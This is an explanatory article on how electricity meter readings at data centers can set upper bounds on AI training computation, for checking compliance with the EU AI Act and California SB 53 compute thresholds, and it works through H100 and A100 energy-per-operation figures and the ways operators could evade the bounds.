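# Upper and lower bounds on AI computation inferred from electricity use

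## What does an electricity meter record when computers train a model?

A data center's electricity use puts an upper limit on how much computation its machines can have carried out, because every arithmetic operation uses some energy. However, high electricity use does not show that a large computation took place, since idle chips, cooling equipment and wasted work also use power.

Several laws now attach duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the developer reports the amount used. An outside party checking that figure (a verifier) could ask the data center's operator for logs from the chips, but the operator controls the hardware and software that produce them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that a meter on the power feed avoids this problem because its readings reach the verifier without passing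 through the operator's machines. Inspectors could fit such meters to existing sites and guard them against tampering. It is harder to determine how much can be inferred from the readings.

### Energy, operations and the legal thresholds

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy. Engineers measure energy in joules and power in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. Utilities bill for energy in kilowatt-hours. A 1,000-watt heater running for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules. A data center drawing a steady 100 megawatts (100 million watts) uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day.

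Computation is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each is an addition or multiplication of numbers held in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Chips work faster when they store numbers in shorter formats, which range from FP32 (32 bits per number) through BF16 and FP16 (16 bits) to FP8 and INT8 (8 bits, with INT8 limited to whole numbers). Kimpson and colleagues give the published peak rates of NVIDIA's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, as 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats and 624 trillion in INT8.

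Training a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, so the number of these operations (FLOP) is a natural measure of the size of the job. A language model has parameters, the values that training adjusts, and learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many. Total training computation is therefore close to 6 × parameters × tokens. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

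Erben and colleagues give several reasons for regulating models by the number of FLOP used to train them. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and third parties such as cloud providers can potentially check it without seeing the model's design. It also tracks cost, which keeps the burden on the richest companies. They concede that the link to capability has weakened as developers put more computation into running models and into generating training data with other models. The number format hardly affects the meaning of the count, since a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of FLOP. Electricity use does depend on the format. Shorter formats use less energy per operation, so two training runs with the same FLOP count can produce quite different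 meter readings.

Under Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this threshold, as shown by the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, reproduced on the web page *General-purpose AI models*. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained its enforcement powers over such models on August 2, including fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's global turnover.

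California's threshold is ten times higher than the European one. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", which includes INT8 arithmetic. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), a compliance guide from July, gives the same threshold. The statute, reproduced by the legislation archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether the legislature should update the definition. Among other factors, it must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4 × 10^25 operations, is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

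### From the site meter to the arithmetic

Transformers step down the high-voltage electricity that arrives at a data center, and battery-backed equipment smooths the supply and bridges short outages. Each stage loses a little energy as heat. Part of what remains runs chillers, pumps, fans and lights, and the rest goes to the computing equipment. Operators track this with power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is total facility energy divided by the energy reaching the computing equipment. A PUE of 1 would mean no losses and no cooling load. At a PUE of 1.25, the computers receive 80 kilowatt-hours for every 100 that the site meter records.

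PUE accounts for the building's overhead but not for how electricity is divided inside each server. The server's power supply loses some electricity when it converts alternating current to direct current. Fans, general-purpose processors, memory, storage and network equipment use some of the rest. In a machine built for AI, the largest share usually goes to the accelerators, chips such as GPUs that specialize in the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Regulators next to each accelerator lower the voltage again, to about one volt.

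Even within the accelerator, only some of the energy goes to switching the transistors that multiply and add. Some leaks through transistors whether or not they are switching, and the rest moves numbers between memory and the arithmetic circuits. A meter at the site boundary records a single total for everything from the chillers to the arithmetic.

The arithmetic circuits are also idle for part of a training run, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Utilization is the model FLOP per second that the run achieves (counting only the operations that the training algorithm requires), divided by the peak rate of the chips. Developers often call it MFU, for model FLOP utilization. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60 percent for language models in practice.

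For the Llama run, Meta used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak rate close to 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At that peak rate, the chips would complete 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in about 27 days. At 40 percent utilization, the same work takes about 67 days, and the cluster draws power the whole time.

### Hardware operations and model FLOP

The chips often execute more arithmetic operations than the training algorithm requires. The total number they execute, including any that do not serve the training run, is usually called hardware operations.

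To save memory, a developer can discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. This requires a second forward pass, so the chips execute eight operations per parameter per token instead of the six that the algorithm requires. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the developer would report 3.8 × 10^25 model FLOP, but the chips would have executed about 5.1 × 10^25 hardware operations. The electricity meter can reflect only the second figure, because the repeated operations use energy too.

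Recomputation adds a known fraction of extra work, but other extra work follows no formula. A run that crashes has to repeat everything since its last saved state. Researchers start experiments and abandon them, and computers in the same building may be answering customers' queries at the same time. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving abandoned experiments out of a model's official computation total, and they find it hard to say how far that total should include the computation used to generate training data. Where one model's training begins and ends is therefore partly a legal question. The meter total instead includes everything that ran at the site during the metered period and excludes any part of the training done elsewhere.

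Model FLOP performed at a site cannot exceed the hardware operations performed there, provided the developer counts only operations that the chips execute. (Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and Erben and colleagues recommend that developers leave the skipped ones out.) An upper limit on hardware operations is therefore also an upper limit on the site's contribution to training. However, proof that the chips executed at least 10^25 operations would not establish a lower limit on training, because it would not show that any of those operations were used to train a model.

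### Three unknowns in one reading

Kimpson and colleagues build their account of power draw on a standard law for digital circuits. Each time a circuit switches, it charges or discharges a small electrical capacitance, and that takes energy. Chip power is then

*chip power = a × C × V² × f + static power*

where V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, C is the total capacitance of the chip's logic, and a is the fraction of that capacitance that switches on each tick of the clock. Static power is the leakage that continues regardless. If the chip completes n operations per tick, its rate of operations is n × f. Replacing f by the rate divided by n turns the switching term into (a × C × V² / n) × rate, and the part in brackets is an amount of energy per operation. Clock frequency has dropped out of it, although a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage and so raises the cost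 indirectly.

Static power then joins cooling, conversion losses and the other loads described above, and the whole becomes

**power = (energy per operation × rate of operations) + overhead power**

Adding this up over the metered period gives the form that matters for an electricity total:

**energy = (average energy per operation × operations) + overhead energy**

This average weights each operation equally, so an hour in which the chips perform nine-tenths of the operations gets nine-tenths of the weight.

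The meter supplies the left-hand side. The verifier knows none of the three quantities on the right, and the operator has considerable control over each of them. Energy per operation depends on the number format, the voltage, how far the numbers travel from memory, and the values being multiplied, since multiplying by zero switches few transistors. Kimpson and colleagues cite estimates for an older generation of chips that range from 0.03 to 100 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per operation across formats and memory locations. A meter outside the chip cannot measure these factors separately. The operator also sets fan speeds and idle states, which affect overhead, and cooling demand rises with the load, so the verifier cannot measure overhead once when the load is low and subtract that figure from later readings.

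Suppose a meter on a single machine shows an average draw of 300 watts for one hour, or 1.08 million joules. The figures below are round and illustrative, and each row would produce exactly that reading.

| Average energy per operation | Average overhead power | Operations in the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pJ | 100 W | 7.2 × 10^17 |
| 2 pJ | 100 W | 3.6 × 10^17 |
| 1 pJ | 200 W | 3.6 × 10^17 |
| 2 pJ | 200 W | 1.8 × 10^17 |

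A more accurate meter would not help to choose among the rows. Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect meter throughout their derivation, and the ambiguity remains. Recording power every second instead of one total for the hour does not remove it either, since each second adds one reading and three new unknowns. Many different workloads produce the same power trace, so no procedure can identify a single workload from the trace.

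A verifier can still use outside knowledge. For instance, the chips on site have a minimum achievable energy per operation, and the building has a maximum overhead. Facts like these exclude some combinations of the three unknowns and leave a range of possible operation counts. The **ceiling** is the largest number of hardware operations consistent with the metered energy, given the achievable energies per operation and the possible overheads. The **floor** is the smallest such number. If the four rows of the table were the only possibilities, the ceiling would be 7.2 × 10^17 operations, from the row with the least energy per operation and the least overhead. The floor would be 1.8 × 10^17, from the row with the most energy per operation and the most overhead. An operator who wants to waste electricity can increase both the energy per operation and the overhead.

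## How does an energy total become a ceiling on operations?

Wasted electricity can only lower the number of operations behind a meter reading, so it cannot break a ceiling. The calculation needs two figures. One is the metered energy, E. The other is the best-case energy per operation, e_min, which is the lowest energy that one operation can use on the hardware at the site. If the chips executed N operations, those operations used at least N × e_min joules. The site cannot have spent more energy on arithmetic than it received, so N × e_min is at most E, and therefore

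**N ≤ E / e_min**

The energy equation from the previous section leads to the same result. Solved for operations, it becomes operations = (energy − overhead energy) / average energy per operation. The right-hand side is largest when overhead is zero and every operation uses the minimum energy, since the average cannot be below the minimum.

Idle and stalled chips add to the overhead, and longer number formats or distant memory raise the average energy per operation. Both push the true count further below E / e_min without changing the ceiling. The machine that averaged 300 watts for an hour used 1.08 million joules and needed at least 1 pJ per operation. If the verifier knows nothing about its overhead, the ceiling is the total energy divided by 1 pJ, or 1.08 × 10^18 operations. If the machine had spent half the hour running only its fans, the ceiling would still hold, but it would be further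 above the true count.

The inequality also holds if the energy equation is only roughly right. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that energy rose linearly with the number of operations within each workload, but the slope differed between workloads, so no single conversion rate fits them all. Their limit on undeclared work assumes only that each added operation uses at least some minimum energy. The ceiling requires only a similar assumption, that power is always at least e_min times the rate of operations. Adding that up over the metered period gives the ceiling.

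Estimating the actual number of operations is much harder than calculating a ceiling. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider multiplying the chips' power draw by their energy efficiency at each moment and adding up the results. But efficiency depends on the workload, clock speed, cooling and even wear on the chip, and utilization can be anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. Calculating a ceiling avoids this problem by assuming the best possible efficiency throughout.

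### Removing overhead before dividing

Some of the metered energy certainly went to things other than arithmetic. If inspectors can establish a minimum for that overhead, the verifier may subtract it first:

**N ≤ (E − minimum overhead energy) / e_min**

For the 300-watt machine, a minimum overhead of 100 watts lowers the ceiling from 1.08 × 10^18 operations to 7.2 × 10^17, the figure in the earlier table.

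The verifier may subtract only the minimum overhead, even if typical overhead is well known, because the operator can lower the overhead to hide work. Suppose the verifier subtracts 100 watts, the machine's usual overhead, and the operator then slows the fans to cut overhead to 60 watts, leaving another 40 watts for arithmetic. At 1 pJ per operation, the machine can now complete 8.6 × 10^17 operations in the hour, above the verifier's calculated limit of 7.2 × 10^17.

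Even a single chip's idle power draw varies. Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 at 62.9 watts before any program had started using it and at 96.2 watts just after a heavy workload. The higher reading fell to 76.5 watts over five successive readings as the chip settled. A verifier who subtracted 96.2 watts for every idle A100 would subtract up to 33 watts too much per chip, and the operator could use that margin to hide work.

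If a verifier subtracts idle energy from the total, the correct divisor is the extra energy that each operation adds. Dividing by the total energy per operation effectively subtracts the idle energy twice and can make the ceiling too low. Suppose a chip draws 700 watts while completing 10^15 operations per second, and 100 of those watts flow even when it is idle. In an hour at full speed, it uses 2.52 million joules and completes 3.6 × 10^18 operations. Subtracting the idle energy (0.36 million joules) leaves 2.16 million joules. Dividing that by the total energy per operation, 0.7 pJ, gives a "ceiling" of 3.1 × 10^18 operations, fewer than the chip actually completed. The correct divisor is 600 watts over 10^15 operations per second, or 0.6 pJ, which gives 3.6 × 10^18 operations.

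This marginal energy per operation can be far below the average, which is total energy divided by total operations. In A100 tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the average was higher than the marginal figure by 0.26 pJ in INT8 and 0.39 pJ in FP16. Pumps and lighting don't cause this gap, because a chip's average includes none of their energy.

### A 30-megawatt site over 90 days

A site that averages 30 megawatts for 90 days (2,160 hours) uses 64,800 megawatt-hours, or 64.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh). One GWh is 3.6 × 10^12 joules, so the total is 2.33 × 10^14 joules.

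Suppose all the accelerators are NVIDIA H100s in the SXM version, which plugs directly into a server board. NVIDIA lists a maximum power of 700 watts for this chip, with peak rates of 1,979 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 3,958 trillion in FP8. Both rates assume sparsity, the skipping of multiplications by zero, and are half as high without it, according to an NVIDIA data sheet. The ceiling counts only executed operations, so it should use the lower "dense" rates of about 989 trillion in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8.

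In BF16, 700 watts divided by 989 trillion operations per second is 0.71 pJ per operation. In FP8 it is 0.35 pJ. These quotients serve here as e_min, although a chip running below its rated power might do better. The ceilings are then

- BF16: 2.33 × 10^14 J / 0.71 pJ = 3.3 × 10^26 operations
- FP8: 2.33 × 10^14 J / 0.35 pJ = 6.6 × 10^26 operations

A verifier who does not know which formats the chips used has to take the FP8 figure. The chips could realistically have used FP8 for training as well as for answering queries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift in training from 32-bit to 16-bit formats, and partly to 8-bit ones, between 2019 and 2025. If the verifier could prove that exactly half the operations ran in BF16, the average minimum energy per operation would be 0.53 pJ and the ceiling would be 4.4 × 10^26 operations, but power readings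 cannot prove this. The H100 has the same peak rate in INT8 as in FP8, so the FP8 ceiling also covers the integer operations that California's law counts.

Subtracting overhead lowers the ceilings slightly. If inspectors established that cooling pumps, lighting and network switches together always drew at least 3 megawatts, the verifier could subtract 6.5 GWh from the energy total, and the two ceilings would fall by a tenth, to 3.0 × 10^26 and 5.9 × 10^26 operations.

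All of these figures exceed the European threshold of 10^25 operations and the Californian threshold of 10^26, so the meter reading cannot show that the site stayed below either one. It does rule out a run of 10^27 operations. A real training run at the site would complete far fewer operations than the ceiling allows.

### The least energy that a run can use

By the same inequality, a run of N operations needs at least N × e_min joules. For 10^25 FP8 operations at a minimum of 0.354 pJ each, that is 3.5 × 10^12 joules, or just under 1 GWh.

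The table applies this to H100s. The last two columns spread the energy evenly over 90 days. The table covers the two legal thresholds and the range of limits reported in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Four of the proposals would prohibit training above a stated amount of computation, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

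| Operations | Least energy, FP8 | Least energy, BF16 | Average power, FP8 | Average power, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.10 GWh | 0.20 GWh | 45 kW | 91 kW |
| 10^25 | 0.98 GWh | 2.0 GWh | 0.45 MW | 0.91 MW |
| 10^26 | 9.8 GWh | 20 GWh | 4.5 MW | 9.1 MW |
| 10^27 | 98 GWh | 197 GWh | 45 MW | 91 MW |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes two main ways to show that a group of chips is not being used for a large training run. One is to show that the chips are incapable of it, and the other is to account for enough of their working hours as something else. An energy total below the figure in the table is enough for the first, without any information about what the chips were doing. For example, if an H100 site used 0.5 GWh in a given period, it did not execute 10^25 operations in that period, and the operator can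 prove this without revealing any code.

The thresholds apply to cumulative computation, so the relevant measure is total energy. A site averaging 112 kilowatts could in principle reach 10^25 FP8 operations in a year. The metered period must therefore be as long as the run could have been, and under the Californian law the run includes later fine-tuning.

The minimum energy for a given number of hardware operations also applies to the same number of model FLOP, since model FLOP cannot exceed hardware operations. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have needed at least 7.5 GWh on H100s in BF16. If someone claimed to have trained a model with that many FLOP in BF16 at an H100 site that used 5 GWh, either the claim would be false or part of the training was done elsewhere.

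Even a small facility can use enough electricity that a meter reading cannot rule out computation above the European threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with the computing power of 1,000 H100s draws about 1 megawatt, and that its air-cooled chillers look much like those on a hospital or supermarket. Running at full power for 90 days, such a site would use about 2.2 GWh, which gives an FP8 ceiling of 2.2 × 10^25 operations, above the threshold.

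### Counting chips instead of joules

A verifier who can count the chips can also calculate a limit without an electricity meter. This capacity ceiling is the number of chips times the peak rate per chip times the elapsed time.

To compare the two for the 30-megawatt site, it is necessary to know roughly how many chips the site could hold. The research organization Epoch AI estimates the peak power of a cluster by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82, to allow for processors, switches and storage, and then by PUE. With a PUE of 1.1, an H100 accounts for 700 × 1.82 × 1.1 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts of site power. At full load, 30 megawatts supports some 21,400 chips. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the capacity ceiling is

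21,400 × 989 trillion × 7.776 million = 1.6 × 10^26 operations in BF16

and 3.3 × 10^26 in FP8. In either format this is half the energy ceiling. The energy ceiling treats every joule as if it had gone into an H100 working at its peak rate, and 30 megawatts could feed about 42,900 such chips if servers, cooling and power conversion needed nothing. About half the power at a real site goes to those other uses.

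The figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip is only an estimate. Pilz and colleagues put xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, at 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. For a worldwide total, Epoch AI multiplied chip power by 2.5, which would mean 1.75 kilowatts per H100. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round 1 kilowatt. Across this range of values, the example site would have between 17,100 and 30,000 chips, and its BF16 capacity would be between 1.3 × 10^26 and 2.3 × 10^26 operations.

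None of these numbers can replace a physical count. If most of the site's chips are idle, it may contain many more than its power draw suggests, and a capacity ceiling based on the power draw would be too low. Inspectors have to count the hardware, or meter each server as Baker and colleagues suggest and use cameras and tamper-evident packaging to make sure that nobody bypasses the meters.

Even with a reliable chip count, the capacity ceiling is conservative because it assumes that chips reach their published peak. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, A100s achieved 247 of a published 312 trillion operations per second in FP16, and 308 of 624 trillion in INT8. The verifier should still use the published figures, because an operator with better software might come closer to them.

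Both ceilings are valid at once, and the verifier can use whichever is lower. Capacity depends on the elapsed time and not on how hard the chips worked, so it stays constant when the load drops. The energy ceiling falls in proportion. For 21,400 H100s over 90 days in BF16, the figures are:

| Average site power | Energy ceiling | Capacity ceiling | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 MW | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | Capacity |
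| 15 MW | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | Equal |
| 10 MW | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | Energy |

Metered energy gives a tighter limit than a chip count when average site power is below the rated power of the chips alone, 700 watts each. For a site with these overheads, that threshold is half of full load. Above it, the chip count gives the tighter limit. Kimpson and colleagues find a similar division in their analysis of undeclared work, where energy is the tighter constraint on a lightly used machine and capacity is the tighter constraint on a busy one.

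A verifier with hourly readings can sometimes set a tighter limit than either ceiling for the whole period, by taking the lower of the energy and capacity limits for each hour and adding them up. Suppose the site runs at 30 megawatts for 45 days and at 8 megawatts for the next 45. Over the whole period, the energy ceiling in BF16 is 2.1 × 10^26 operations and the capacity ceiling is 1.6 × 10^26. But chip speed limits the first half to 0.82 × 10^26 operations and energy limits the second half to 0.44 × 10^26, which lowers the ceiling to 1.3 × 10^26. Kimpson and colleagues expect that limits on how the load can vary, including the peak rate at each moment, would let a verifier learn more from a detailed power record than from its total.

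The energy ceiling is most useful where nobody has a trustworthy count of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could be traced to an owning company. They expect that much of the remainder could also be traced, but that on the order of a million chips would still be missing. If an operator secretly moved some of these into a metered building, the capacity ceiling would be wrong. The energy ceiling would remain valid as long as the added chips were no more efficient than the verifier had assumed, because they could not do more arithmetic without using more energy.

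### What the meter and the inspectors have to cover

The inequality holds only if E includes all the energy that reached the chips, and a utility bill may omit power generated on site. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power supplied the first stages of Meta's Orion and xAI's Colossus data centers, and Colossus later used grid electricity at off-peak times and its own generators at peak times. At the example site, an unmetered 10-megawatt generator running for the full 90 days would add 21.6 GWh, enough for 1.1 × 10^26 more operations in BF16 or twice that in FP8.

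Baker and colleagues want inspectors to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. They also suggest comparing the meter readings with the site's cooling equipment, its electrical installations and the heat it gives off. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat, so a site that gives off much more heat than its metered electricity would produce has another source of power.

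Batteries are a smaller problem over long periods. A battery that could run the example site for 15 minutes holds 7.5 megawatt-hours. If it were full at the start of the 90 days and empty at the end, the chips would have received about 0.01 percent more energy than the meter recorded. Batteries matter more for the hour-by-hour calculation, because energy metered in a quiet hour can power arithmetic in a busy one. The verifier would need to meter the battery's output or use intervals much longer than the battery's storage time.

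The ceiling is tighter when the metered energy excludes overhead. A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole site, but their readings include overhead. If the verifier metered only the accelerators in the example, the reading would be about 15 megawatts at full load, and the BF16 energy ceiling would drop to 1.6 × 10^26 operations, the same as the capacity ceiling. Baker and colleagues note that precise measurement at this level might require changing the server design to put a device between each chip and its power supply, for thousands of chips.

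The verifier also has to know which chips are present, since e_min must come from the most efficient hardware on site. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025, almost entirely because of better chips. At that pace, the minimum energy needed for a given number of operations falls by about a quarter every year. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster of NVIDIA's newer GB200 systems with a peak rate of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That works out to 0.5 pJ per operation, including cooling and all other overhead, which is less than the 0.71 pJ an H100 chip alone uses in BF16. A verifier who mistook GB200s for H100s running in BF16 would set the ceiling too low, and the operator could exceed it.

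The necessary figures are not public for some chips. Epoch AI could not find the rated power of certain Chinese chips or of Google's TPU v5p. Published figures come from the manufacturer, which might have reason to help the operator, especially if both are in the same country. Baker and colleagues propose that verifiers check a chip's peak performance against known reference chips, or take sample chips apart layer by layer and scan their circuits.

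Finally, the ceiling applies to one site and one period, but developers can divide a training run among several locations, each of which processes part of the data and exchanges its results with the others. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighboring data center buildings, and that NVIDIA tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI concludes that a run spread over 23 sites and 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable would be technically feasible.

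Two sites with ceilings of 6 × 10^24 operations are each below the European threshold, but together they could have trained a model that exceeds it. A verifier can add the ceilings of all the sites a developer might have used, provided that the meters at each site cover the same run from beginning to end. The total does not limit how much computation took place at unknown sites, which have no meters.

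## How little energy can one operation use?

The ceiling is the metered energy divided by the minimum energy per operation, so any error in that minimum carries over in full. If a verifier assumes a minimum of 1 pJ but the operator's chips can achieve 0.8 pJ, the operator can execute 25 percent more operations than the calculated ceiling. Assuming too low a minimum keeps the ceiling valid but raises it, and a ceiling far above every legal threshold is of little use.

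### What makes an operation cheap

The operator can affect the energy per operation through the number format, the data values, where the chip stores the data, and the voltage.

A circuit that multiplies 32-bit numbers uses more energy per result than one that multiplies 8-bit numbers, because it has many more transistors and more of them switch. The energy also depends on the data, since a wire uses switching energy only when its bit changes. A chip that multiplies zeros by zeros receives the same bits on every clock cycle, so far fewer of its transistors switch than when every bit flips from one number to the next.

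Fetching a number from the main memory beside the chip takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading it from memory on the chip, according to estimates that Kimpson and colleagues cite. Matrix multiplication spreads that energy over many operations because it uses each number repeatedly. In the product of two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices, each number takes part in 2,048 multiplications.

The minimum energy per operation depends partly on software, so it can fall after a chip is made. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) broke down the energy that a B200, a chip from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, uses during a large FP8 matrix multiplication. With the default software, moving data took 17.9 percent of the energy. They reorganized the calculation so that the chip fetched less data, which cut that share to 12.6 percent and the total energy by 5.5 percent.

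Switching energy is proportional to the square of voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10 percent cuts that energy by 19 percent. Chips lower their voltage when they slow their clocks. Liu and colleagues found that voltage hardly changes at low clock speeds and rises steeply near the top speed. An operator can therefore reduce the energy per operation by running a chip somewhat below its top speed, but slowing it further saves little.

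### Sixty combinations on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects on a single NVIDIA A100. Each test repeatedly multiplied two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices for about 1.5 seconds. Each multiplication takes 2 × 2,048³ operations, or about 17 billion, regardless of the values in the matrices. To get the energy per operation, they divided the energy recorded by the chip's built-in counter by the total number of operations.

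They tested every combination of five number formats (FP32, TF32, BF16, FP16 and INT8), two memory placements and six data patterns. TF32 takes 32-bit numbers but multiplies them at lower precision, in the chip's specialized matrix circuits. In one memory placement, the chip reused a single pair of matrices, which in the shorter formats fit easily into its 40-megabyte cache. In the other, it rotated through eight pairs, so it had to fetch each pair from main memory again.

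The simplest data pattern was all zeros. Another used only the values 0 to 3, and a third used random numbers with every other column set to zero. Two more were entirely random, one drawn evenly from a range and the other from a bell curve to stand in for the data in a real model. The last was a checkerboard in which neighboring numbers differed in every bit.

Of the combinations tested, zeros in INT8 used the least energy, at 0.786 pJ per operation, and the checkerboard in FP32 used the most, at 19.5 pJ, about 25 times as much. To separate the effects, Kimpson and colleagues varied one choice while holding the other two fixed and divided the highest energy per operation by the lowest. The table gives the median ratio.

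| Choice | Range | Highest cost ÷ lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP32 to INT8 | 13.5 |
| Data values | Zeros to checkerboard | 1.88 |
| Memory placement | Main memory or cache | 1.04 |
| Voltage | None tested | About 1.5 (assumed) |

Memory placement made little difference because these tests reused each number many times. Kimpson and colleagues expect a larger effect in work that does less arithmetic on each number it fetches. Such work uses more energy per operation, so the ceiling still holds.

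Two other studies of A100s, both cited in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), also show that data values affect power use. Bhalachandra and colleagues (2022) ran the same 64-bit matrix multiplication with fixed and with random values. With random values, the GPU drew 67 percent more power and ran about 4 percent slower, so each operation used about 1.7 times as much energy. Gregersen and colleagues (2024) tried other variations and found that power changed by up to nearly 40 percent.

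The missing voltage test is the most serious gap in establishing a reliable minimum. Kimpson and colleagues could not set the clock on their computing cluster, and it stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz. They get their factor of 1.5 by assuming that the voltage can vary by 10 percent either side of about 1 volt, since (1.1/0.9)² is about 1.5. An operator with full control of the chips could choose a lower voltage than any of the tests used.

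Differences between individual chips are smaller. Kimpson and colleagues repeated the key measurements on three more A100s, and the results agreed to within 2 to 3 percent. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter, so the researchers assumed an error of up to 5 percent. A careful verifier would lower the measured minimum by at least 5 percent.

### Dividing rated power by peak rate

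A verifier is unlikely to have measurements like these for every chip on a site. The H100 figures in the previous section came instead from dividing the power rating on the data sheet by the published peak rate. The same calculation gives 1.28 pJ per operation for the A100, which has a power rating of 400 watts and an FP16 peak of 312 trillion operations per second.

The lowest energy that Kimpson and colleagues measured for FP16 was 1.10 pJ per operation. A ceiling on computation calculated from 1.28 pJ would be 14 percent too low, and an operator could exceed it by multiplying zeros on an ordinary A100.

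The shortcut fails here because a chip can run at its peak rate without drawing its full rated power. The rating is the most the chip may draw over a sustained period, and the chip draws less when the work is easy. At 1.10 pJ per operation, the A100 would draw only 343 watts even at its full published rate.

If the H100 has the same margin of error, the ceilings for the 30-megawatt site rise from 3.3 × 10^26 to 3.8 × 10^26 operations in BF16 and from 6.6 × 10^26 to 7.7 × 10^26 in FP8. Overhead would probably offset this error if the meter covers the whole site, because about half of the energy never reaches the accelerators, but nothing would offset it if the meter covers only the accelerators.

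For harder work, the shortcut can err in the other direction, because a chip that reaches its power limit slows its clock and falls short of the published peak. Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026) observed this on H100s in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*. Reducing data movement freed enough power for a faster clock and raised throughput by up to 3 percent.

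The gap is larger on the B200. Liu and colleagues ran an FP8 multiplication of about 1.1 × 10^12 operations on a B200 at its limit of 1,000 watts, using random numbers from a bell curve. It used 403 millijoules with the best routine in NVIDIA's library and 381 millijoules with theirs, or 0.37 and 0.35 pJ per operation. The shortcut gives 0.24 pJ for Blackwell in FP8, so the ceiling would hold for this workload. But random numbers were among the data that used the most energy on the A100. If zeros save as much on a B200, the energy per operation would fall to about 0.18 pJ, and the shortcut would again set the ceiling too low.

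The choice of power rating also matters. According to the hardware news site Wccftech, Blackwell chips can be rated at up to 1,200 watts and the later Blackwell Ultra at up to 1,400. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) tested machines with limits of 1,000 and 1,100 watts. A lower limit forces the chip to run at a lower clock speed and voltage during heavy work, so each operation uses less energy. A verifier who uses the shortcut should therefore start from the lowest power limit at which the chip is sold and still allow a margin for easy data.

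### Average and marginal cost

The 60 measurements are averages, so they include the chip's idle power, which adds less energy to each operation the faster the chip runs. An idle draw of 80 watts adds about 4 pJ to each FP32 operation at the A100's peak of 19.5 trillion operations per second, but only 0.26 pJ to each INT8 operation at the 308 trillion per second that Kimpson and colleagues reached.

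A different experiment measured the additional energy used by each operation. Every test lasted 10 seconds and began with the same FP16 work, which kept the chip busy for 30 percent of the time. The chip then multiplied a varying number of zero-filled matrices and idled for the remaining time. Because the added work replaced idle time, the increase in energy from one test to the next did not include the idle draw.

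The increase came to 0.53 pJ per operation in INT8 and 0.77 pJ in FP16. Allowing for statistical error, Kimpson and colleagues use 0.51 and 0.76 pJ as minimums. The A100 now has three candidates for the best case in each format:

| A100 figure | INT8 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power ÷ peak rate | 0.64 pJ | 1.28 pJ |
| Cheapest measured average | 0.79 pJ | 1.10 pJ |
| Marginal cost, lower limit | 0.51 pJ | 0.76 pJ |

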